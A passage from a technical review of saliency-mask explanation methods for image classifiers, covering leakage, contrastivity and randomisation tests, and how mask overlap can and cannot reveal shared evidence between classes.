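Jethani and colleagues looked for leakage in heart recordings, photographs of the retina and hospital discharge summaries. For each dataset, they trained a separate classifier on randomly masked inputs so that it would be familiar with hidden features. They then revealed the features in the order each explanation method gave and measured the log-probability of the true label. On all three datasets, many of the seven class-dependent methods, when they used the true label, led to a higher log-probability with part of the input revealed than with all of it.

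Leakage could be the cause, but the separate classifier might also work better with fewer features. To estimate this effect, Jethani and colleagues used two methods that can't leak on average. These sometimes exceeded the full-input result too, but by less than the class-dependent methods did. The difference suggests that leakage caused most of the class-dependent methods' excess.

Their remedy is to preserve the probabilities of all classes instead of the probability of one. They call such methods distribution-aware. The methods prefer features that keep this divergence small:

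divergence = sum over all classes k of p(k) × log(p(k) / q(k))

where p(k) is the probability of class k for the full input and q(k) its probability for the visible part. The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. For the dog with both marks, the values are:

| Visible regions | Area | Probability of A | Probability of B | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.40 |
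| Body and A's mark | 35% | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.43 |
| Both marks | 10% | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.06 |
| Body | 30% | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.005 |

By this measure, the mask that favours A is worse than showing nothing. Showing only the body comes closest to the original probabilities, but the body has neither of the marks that distinguish the breeds. The remedy therefore stops the mask from exaggerating A's probability, but the resulting mask may no longer show how the classifier tells A from B.

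The distribution-aware methods also had only a modest practical advantage once the class-dependent methods used the predicted class instead of the true label. Jethani and colleagues averaged the log-probability over all numbers of visible features. Distribution-aware methods scored best on the heart recordings (−0.068, compared with −0.069 for Grad-CAM) and the retinal photographs (−1.400, compared with −1.443 for Integrated Gradients). On the discharge summaries, two class-dependent methods scored slightly higher (−0.614, compared with −0.618). The distribution-aware methods don't optimise this average directly, so they aren't guaranteed to score highest on it.

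#### What a mask for one class is meant to show

One could reply that a mask for class A is meant to show what supports A, not how likely A is. Jethani and colleagues partly agree. They consider class-dependent methods useful for finding what raises or lowers the probability of one fixed class, such as which parts of a molecule help it inhibit bacteria. They leave open how to evaluate such explanations.

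For the dog with both marks, the reply is correct about A's logit. Only the body and A's mark raise it, so B's mark should not be included. The mask becomes misleading when someone takes it as a summary of the photograph. Jethani and colleagues illustrate the danger with a discharge summary that says a patient "denies chest pain". If the explanation omits "denies", a patient with a 55% chance of returning to hospital might appear to have an 80% chance.

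Showing the original probabilities of A and B next to the mask would prevent the most serious misunderstanding, and adding a second mask for B would show the evidence for that class. Jethani and colleagues warn that comparing the explanations for every class may be too much to ask of users. This is an obstacle with 1,000 classes, but much less of one when only two or three similar classes are plausible.

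A high class probability doesn't prove that a mask is faithful, because the probability also rises when the mask hides evidence for a rival class. This affected the results of the ROAD test that removes the least relevant pixels first. Integrated Gradients gives negative values to pixels that count against the class, so the test removes those pixels at the start. Trędowicz and colleagues observed that the probability then rose above its value for the unmasked image. On this test, Integrated Gradients scored 83.1 for ViT-B/16, while SEAMS scored 80.2. The gains in confidence from P-TAME's masks may have a similar cause.

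A test could avoid rewarding masks that raise a class's probability above the original by measuring how far the masked probability is from the original in either direction. For the dog with both marks, a mask that raises A's probability from 0.50 to 0.88 would then have an error of 0.38 instead of a high score. SEAMS already penalises such a mask during optimisation, but the benchmark doesn't.

### Output contrastivity

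Output contrastivity measures compare the masks that a method produces for different classes on the same image. Less overlap between the masks gives a better score. The comparison of saliency maps for CASE was one such test. These measures can detect a method that highlights the same object whichever class the user selects.

Contrastivity scores can mislead when the classifier uses the same pixels for both classes. In the original two-breed example, the mask for A's logit covers the body and the facial mark, which make up 35% of the image, and the mask for B's logit covers the body, which makes up 30%. The overlap is 30 / 35 = 86% of their combined area, which is a poor contrastivity score even though both masks are correct.

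Some uninformative masks would score better on overlap. If a trained network leaves the mask for B empty, the overlap is zero. On average, two random masks that each cover 5% of the image share only about 3% of their combined area. CASE also has an advantage on overlap measures because it removes shared evidence by design.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorts their measures into 41 groups. It emphasises that there is usually no correct explanation to compare with, and that people can't reliably tell whether an unexpected explanation comes from a faulty method or a flawed model. Overlapping masks are ambiguous in the same way, because either the method or the classifier may have failed to separate the classes.

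As with contrastive masks, hiding the overlapping region and measuring the change in both logits can help decide between them. Comparing different pairs of classes also helps. A good method should produce more overlap for two similar breeds than for a breed and an unrelated object, and a single target for overlap across all pairs does not account for this difference.

### Randomising the classifier's weights

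A mask might follow the edges and colours of a photograph without depending on anything the classifier has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests for this by replacing the classifier's trained weights with random ones and computing the saliency map again. The weights can be replaced all at once, layer by layer through the network, or in a single layer only. If the map hardly changes, it can't explain what the classifier has learned.

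Trędowicz and colleagues randomised all the network's weights and recomputed the SEAMS masks for 100 ImageNet photographs. The old and new masks overlapped by only 4% of their combined area, whereas masks from repeated runs on the same trained network overlapped by about 60%. The masks therefore aren't just outlines of the edges in the photograph. Trędowicz and colleagues didn't randomise the layers separately, which could have shown whether the masks also depend on the last layer, where the network separates the classes.

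The test needs an extra step when a trained network produces the masks. Once trained, the Explainer receives only the photograph, so changing VGG-16's weights afterwards can't affect its masks. A researcher would have to train a new Explainer against the randomised classifier and compare its masks with the original Explainer's.

Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence of class-specificity. A method that highlights the whole dog for both breed A and breed B could produce very different masks after randomisation and still fail to distinguish the breeds. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also found that the outcome changes with the data and the task, so a method may pass or fail for reasons unrelated to its quality.

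That paper uses images containing more than one object and trains separate networks on different tasks, such as recognising a digit or a shape. The evidence for each network therefore has a known correct location, and the maps should move from one object to the other when the task changes. Plain and guided backpropagation, two gradient-based methods, passed this version of the test.

A similar design could test masks for entangled classes. Researchers could generate images of animals with identical bodies and different facial marks, train one classifier to recognise the type of animal and another to recognise the breed on the same images, and compute masks for both. Only the breed classifier would need the facial marks. Before using the masks as a reference, the researchers would still have to hide the bodies and the marks separately, because a classifier may not use the features they intended.

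## What the masks show about entangled classes

If two classes depend on the same part of a photograph, their masks should cover the same pixels. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area where the masks overlap divided by their combined area. This value depends on the optimiser's settings as well as on entanglement, so a high value is not direct evidence that the classes are entangled.

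### Overlap between two class masks

In the two-breed example, the body always adds 4 points to the logits of both breeds. The overlap between the masks for A and B still changes with the class score and with λ, the price of area:

| Class score | λ | Mask for A | Mask for B | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Below 13.3 | Body and facial mark | Body | 0.86 |
| Logit | 13.3 to 40 | Facial mark | Empty | 0 |
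| Log-probability | Below 0.37 | Body and facial mark | Body | 0.86 |
| Log-probability | 0.37 to 1.32 | Facial mark | Body | 0 |
| Log-probability | 1.32 to 17.2 | Facial mark | Empty | 0 |

At λ = 1, the masks for the two logits overlap by 0.86, while the masks for the two log-probabilities have no pixel in common. Someone who saw only the log-probability masks would conclude that the breeds share no evidence.

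The log-probability masks differ because the body's contribution depends on what else the mask shows. On its own, the body raises the log-probability of either breed by 0.40, which exceeds the 0.30 penalty for including it. But the mask for A already shows the facial mark, and adding the body then raises the log-probability by only 0.11. A strong enough coverage penalty would bring the body back into A's mask and return the overlap to 0.86.

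Logits avoid this problem in the example because the regions' contributions add up. A region enters a mask when its contribution divided by its area is greater than λ. It enters both masks only if the smaller of its two contributions passes this test, so:

overlap = area of regions whose smaller contribution passes / area of regions whose larger contribution passes

When λ is below 13.3, the masks for both breeds include the body, but only A's includes the facial mark, so the overlap is 0.30 / 0.35 = 0.86.

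Two masks are comparable only if they use the same class score, λ and fill, since each can change which regions pass. The starting mask, the number of steps and the threshold that turns soft masks into binary ones should match too. Comparing two classifiers is harder because the effect of λ depends on the scale of the logits. If a second classifier gave exactly twice the logits, the same λ would restrict its masks less, and the body would stay in both masks until λ reached 26.7.

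Even with identical settings, overlap measures only the area the masks share, not how strongly that area supports each class. If the body added only 0.5 points to B instead of 4, it would still be in both masks at λ = 1, and the overlap would still be 0.86.

The minimum and maximum of the overlap scale also need adjusting. Repeated SEAMS runs for the same class overlap by only about 0.6, so two classes with the same evidence should reach about 0.6, not 1. Two random masks that each cover 1.5% of an image overlap by about 0.008 on average, but real masks tend to fall on the main object and will overlap more than that by coincidence. The overlap between two unrelated classes that both score well on the photograph would be a more realistic minimum.

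Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, face similar difficulties with masks over a network's weights instead of an image's pixels. They use both intersection over union and the intersection divided by the size of the smaller mask. The latter is 1 for breeds A and B, because the mask for B lies entirely inside the mask for A. It is useful when one class needs much more of the image than the other.

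Studies that select weights mostly avoid drawing conclusions from the amount of overlap alone, because it is unclear how much sharing to expect. They remove the selected weights and measure how much the network's performance drops. The equivalent test for input masks is to hide the region where two masks overlap.

### Neighbouring objects

Trędowicz and colleagues computed masks for two classes in a photograph of an ice-cream sundae with chocolate sauce. The small vision transformer ViT-S/16 gave "ice cream" a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44. The ice-cream mask covered the white scoop at the bottom of the glass, and the chocolate-sauce mask covered the brown drizzle on top. A third mask, which preserved the network's internal vector for the whole image, covered both.

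The two class masks clearly select different things. The chocolate-sauce mask falls on the sauce, while Fong and Vedaldi's mask for the same class fell on a spoon. But Trędowicz and colleagues don't report how much the two masks overlap, and this is their only example with two classes.

The method also makes a large overlap unlikely. The final budgets were 0.016 and 0.014, so each mask covers less than 2% of the image. The budgets could never have become very large, because SEAMS gives them a weight of 2 in its loss. A budget above 0.11 would add more than 0.22 to the loss, while an empty mask that brought the probability of "ice cream" down to 0 would have an error of only 0.47² = 0.22.

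Shared evidence could also come from the blurred surroundings. On ten test images, the classifier gave the chosen class an average probability of 0.93 when the pixels in SEAMS masks were shown on a blurred background, and 0.68 when they were shown on plain grey. The blurred shape of a dessert in a glass might support both "ice cream" and "chocolate sauce" without appearing in either mask.

Ice cream and chocolate sauce are next to each other in the photograph, but they don't look alike. The same is true of most examples in which a mask extends beyond its object. Stalder and colleagues found that a mask for "train" included the tracks, and all the methods they compared identified the tracks as important.

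Their other two examples are less certain. The Explainer's mask for a horse included some bars below the animal, but four other methods placed most of the importance on the objects themselves. For a boat, the Explainer marked parts of the boat and a large area of water, Grad-CAM marked only the water, and iGOS++ marked mostly the boat. Dabkowski and Gal found that their masks for "ski" and "bearskin" also included the surroundings, and suggest that the classifier needs this supporting evidence because the objects alone are hard to recognise.

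None of these examples proves that two classes share evidence. Stalder and colleagues' examples come from VOC-2007, which has no class for tracks or water, so these regions can be context for "train" and "boat" without supporting a class of their own. They would count as shared evidence only if they also raised the score of another class, for example if water raised the scores of both "boat" and "bird".

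### Classes that look alike

Cats and dogs are a better test. The cross-class experiment by Stalder and colleagues also included photographs of dogs, and the table shows the average probability that VGG-16 gave to "dog" under each mask. Without a mask, the average was 58.0%, compared with 5% by chance. The RISE mask is an average of many random masks, with more weight given to those that preserve the class score.

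| Source of the masks | Dog mask | Cat mask | Person mask | Bottle mask | Car mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | 57.6% | 5.9% | 4.6% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 41.9% | 8.2% | 4.4% | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| RISE | 45.1% | 23.7% | 22.8% | 19.6% | 20.3% |
| Dabkowski and Gal's loss, adapted | 61.2% | 57.6% | 58.8% | 41.4% | 34.8% |

With every method, the cat mask preserves more of the dog's probability than the bottle and car masks do, as would be expected if the cat and dog classes share evidence. But the difference between the cat and bottle masks ranges from 1.3 percentage points for the Explainer to 16.2 for the adapted loss, even though the classifier is the same. The masks therefore don't give a usable estimate of how much evidence cat and dog share.

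The comparison also can't separate the effect of two classes looking alike from the effect of their appearing together. Stalder and colleagues chose cats and dogs because they often appear in similar settings, so a cat mask might preserve a sofa that is evidence for both classes. The mask might also include part of the dog only because the network that predicts the masks confuses the two animals.

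Classes that look nothing alike can also appear entangled. With the Explainer, photographs of people kept an average "person" probability of 8.9% under the bottle mask, compared with 5.8% to 6.6% under the car, cat and dog masks. In the other direction, photographs of bottles kept a "bottle" probability of only 2.7% under the person mask, which is below chance. This may be because bottle masks sometimes include part of the person holding the bottle, while a visible person draws probability away from "bottle". An overlap measure would hide this difference because it gives the same value in both directions.

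Dabkowski and Gal's mask network filters image features using class vectors, and these vectors provide evidence about many more look-alike classes. Dabkowski and Gal plotted the vectors with t-SNE, which arranges points on a plane so that similar ones tend to lie close together. The vectors for similar dogs were close together, and those for fungi and geographical formations formed their own clusters.

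Similar vectors produce similar masks. Suppose the vector is (2, 1) for breed A and (2, −1) for breed B, and the image features are (3, 0) on the body and (1, 3) on the face. On the body, the dot product is 6 for both breeds, so the filter lets through 99.8% of the features. On the face, the dot product is 5 for A and −1 for B, so the filter lets through 99% for A and 27% for B. The later layers would then receive the body under both masks, and the face mainly under A's.

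However, the vectors belong to the mask network, not the classifier it explains. They were fitted to the features of a separate ResNet-50, so breeds could lie close together because the ResNet-50 represents them similarly. The plot also offers only a visual comparison. A stronger test would measure the distance between the vectors for many class pairs and compare it with how often the explained classifier confuses those classes.

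### The same photograph in two networks

Trędowicz and colleagues compared the masks for one class across two networks, ViT-S/16 and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-Tiny, with the same settings. The masks overlapped by only 0.13 on average. At that overlap, two masks of equal size share about 23% of their pixels. Masks from repeated runs on one network overlap by about 0.6, so random variation explains little of the difference between networks.

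The masks therefore show how a particular network responds to the photograph, so two classes that share pixels in one network may not share them in another. Masks that preserved the networks' internal vectors differed just as much, with an overlap of 0.13. Trędowicz and colleagues also compared masks from larger versions of both networks and saw the same pattern, but they give no overlap figures.

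They conclude that different architectures rely on distinct visual evidence. The full results of their test on a second network, which kept 10% of the pixels, suggest a weaker conclusion:

| Pixels kept | Class probability in ViT-S/16 | Class probability in ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| Mask from ViT-S/16 | 58.8% | 53.6% |
| Mask from ConvNeXt-Tiny | 60.3% | 67.7% |
| Random pixels | 51.6% | 43.9% |

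The ViT-S/16 masks beat random pixels by 7.2 points on their own network and by 9.7 points on ConvNeXt-Tiny, so the evidence they select is at least as useful to the other network. The ConvNeXt-Tiny masks are more specific to their own network, since their advantage falls from 23.8 points there to 8.7 on ViT-S/16. Still, both networks can use pixels that their own masks leave out.

An image may contain several sets of features that are each sufficient for the prediction, which could explain this. Trędowicz and colleagues credit *What Made You Do This?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) with formalising explanation through sufficiency. Its method searches for minimal sets of input features that preserve a prediction. Many photographs in the experiments of Li's group contained several such sets. Two networks may be able to use all the sets in a photograph even when their masks select different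 ones.

Multiple subsets cause the same problem in comparisons of two classes within one network. Suppose a photograph shows two breed A dogs of equal size, and the second dog adds nothing to the logits once the first is visible. A mask for A's logit needs the body and facial mark of one dog, and a mask for B's logit needs one body. The masks overlap by 0.86 if they select the same dog and not at all if they select different dogs, even though the classifier uses the same kind of evidence in both cases.

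A fairer comparison would use several sufficient subsets for each class and take the closest match across the two classes. Three subsets for A and two for B would give six comparisons. Taking the best of six makes a coincidental match more likely, so the control pair of unrelated classes would need to be compared the same way.

Trained mask networks can have the opposite problem and make classifiers look too similar. Dabkowski and Gal's mask networks, which shared an encoder, produced noticeably different masks only for AlexNet, an older and less accurate classifier. Those masks were slightly larger, which Dabkowski and Gal suggest is because AlexNet needs more evidence to recognise an object.

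### Shared features inside the network

Researchers can also look for shared evidence in the network itself. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the last layer calculates each logit from 2,048 features, and nearly every feature has a nonzero weight for nearly every class. Counting the features that two classes share would therefore reveal very little.

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, solve this by keeping the features and replacing the last layer. They fit new weights by minimising:

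prediction error + strength × [mix × sum of absolute weights + (1 − mix) / 2 × sum of squared weights]

Penalizing the weights' absolute values pushes many of them to exactly zero, while penalizing their squares keeps the rest small. An ImageNet classifier can stay nearly as accurate as the original with only 20 to 30 features per class. The version used for most of the tests was 72.2% accurate, compared with 74.0% for the ordinary last layer.

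The selected features also account for most of the classifier's performance. The sparse layer reached 69.8% using only the ten features with the largest weights for each class, and only 10.8% using all the others. For the ordinary layer, the figures were 58.5% and 55.2%, so its ten largest weights are a poor guide to how it classifies.

Wong and colleagues found that the more features two classes share in the sparse layer, the more often the classifier confuses them. For example, it confused "pier" and "suspension bridge" at rates of 16% in one direction and 24% in the other. This correlation across pairs of classes supports the idea that shared features make classes hard to separate, but it doesn't show which feature caused a particular mistake.

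For individual mistakes, they calculate how much each feature favours the wrong class over the correct one:

score of feature = weight for wrong class × activation − weight for correct class × activation

They then set only the feature with the highest score to zero. This corrected over 30% of the errors in the sparse ImageNet classifier and 26%, or 5,673 images, in a version trained to resist adversarial changes.

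This score is the feature's contribution to the margin, so a feature that supports both classes equally scores 0. The corrections must therefore come from removing features that favour the wrong class. This is consistent with the correlation with shared features if shared features bring two classes close together and a smaller feature that favours one class decides between them. Suppose the breed A dog also had a mark worth 3 points to B. The logits would be 6 for A and 7 for B, and removing the mark would correct the mistake, even though most of B's score comes from the body.

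Wong and colleagues also tried to distinguish features of an object from features of its surroundings. They selected 1,000 pairs of classes that shared a feature and, for each class, the three images that activated the feature most strongly. Annotators looked for a common pattern and decided whether it belonged to each object or to its surroundings. They most often described patterns in the colour and shape of objects. One sample task paired "marimba" with "ice lolly", which shows that a network can use the same feature for classes that are neither closely related nor usually seen together.

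In a test of features of the surroundings, adding water by hand to photographs of other objects could change the sparse classifier's answer to "snorkel", and adding a chain-link fence could change it to "ballplayer". Some of these edits also fooled the original classifier. A similar test would help with the train masks. If pasting tracks into photographs without a train raises the score for "train", the classifier responds to tracks.

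Csordás and colleagues looked for weights that only one class needs, the opposite of shared features. They kept a trained network's weights fixed and learned a mask that keeps or removes each one, with a penalty for keeping weights. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, they first learned a mask using all ten classes, then ten more masks, each learned with one class left out. They used the same output-layer mask throughout so the omitted class could still receive a score.

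Accuracy fell sharply on the missing class but only a little on the other nine. Each class therefore depends on some weights that matter little to the others. When the missing class was "airplane", the network tended to classify airplanes as birds or ships. Csordás and colleagues point out that all three often appear against a blue background. Removing the airplane's own weights apparently left the shared evidence from the surroundings, much as hiding the facial mark leaves breeds A and B tied.

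The other nine classes may also use these weights when the network runs normally, because the penalty removes any weight they don't need, including those they would use if available but can replace with others. Csordás and colleagues also note that their results assume a network with enough capacity for its dataset. A network of similar size trained on 1,000 classes may share more weights between them.

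### Evidence behind a low score

A network can contain evidence for a class even when that class's score is close to zero. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri studied this in *Hidden, Not Deleted* (2026) with a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. The input has 16 features and the compressed version has only four numbers, so the features have to share them. In their clearest case, two features, A and B, point in opposite directions along the same line.

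Removing that line from the compressed version would delete both features. Samanta and colleagues instead trained the output for B to stay near zero and kept the part of the network that compresses the input fixed. The output then almost stopped distinguishing inputs with B from inputs without it, with an AUROC of 0.505, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Restoring a single constant, the bias of B's output, raised the AUROC to 0.815, which shows that the network still contained the information about B.

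The recovery was incomplete. At a false-positive rate of about 1%, the restored output detected only 35.5% of the inputs that contained B. Recovery failed completely when the compressing part of the network kept learning during suppression. Restoring the bias then gave an AUROC of 0.501, and a separate linear classifier could barely detect B in the compressed version (AUROC 0.511).

The autoencoder is far simpler than an image classifier, but the two-breed example shows how a hidden class could affect masks. If the constant in breed B's logit were 10 points lower, B's probability for the full photograph would be below 0.00001, and it would stay close to zero whichever pixels the mask showed. A SEAMS mask for this probability would be empty, because showing any pixels would increase the loss. A mask that matches B's logit would still select the body, because the body still raises that logit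 by 4 points. An empty mask for a class probability is therefore only a weak sign that the classifier has no shared evidence for that class.

### Different features in the same pixels

Two classes may use the same pixels through different features. Suppose one classifier has a fur-texture feature that adds 4 points to both breeds. In a second classifier, fur texture adds 4 points to A only, and the shape of the legs adds 4 points to B only. The facial mark adds 2 points to A in both. Assume also that blurring the body removes the texture but preserves the shape. The table gives the logits of A and B:

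| Body | Classifier with a shared feature | Classifier with separate features |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 6 and 4 | 6 and 4 |
| Covered by a neutral fill | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Blurred | 2 and 0 | 2 and 4 |

With a neutral fill, any mask that shows or hides the whole body gives the same logits in both classifiers. The masks for A and B would overlap by 0.86 in both, although only the first classifier uses the same feature for both breeds. Hiding the overlapping region and measuring both logits doesn't distinguish the classifiers either, because both logits fall by 4 points in each.

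Changing the fill to blur does reveal the difference between the classifiers. In the second classifier, B keeps its 4 points and becomes the leading class, so a mask for B's logit no longer has to include the body. This works only because one feature is fine and the other coarse. If the features were two different fur textures, blur would remove both, and the classifiers would again look the same.

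Looking inside the network can separate such features, but it can also make shared evidence look separate. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add two pairs of numbers, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. The task is the same for both pairs, so one set of weights could in principle perform both additions, but a feedforward network largely learned the operation twice. When they removed the weights it needed for the first pair, its accuracy on that pair fell to 20%, while its accuracy on the second pair was still 94%.

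An image classifier might likewise learn two features that respond to the same fur, one for each breed. Such duplicates may be less common when both classes receive the same image, because the separate inputs in the addition task probably discouraged sharing features. If a classifier does learn duplicates, a count of shared features would treat the breeds as separate, even though any change to the fur would affect both logits. Editing the fur in the photograph and recording both logits would detect this shared evidence.
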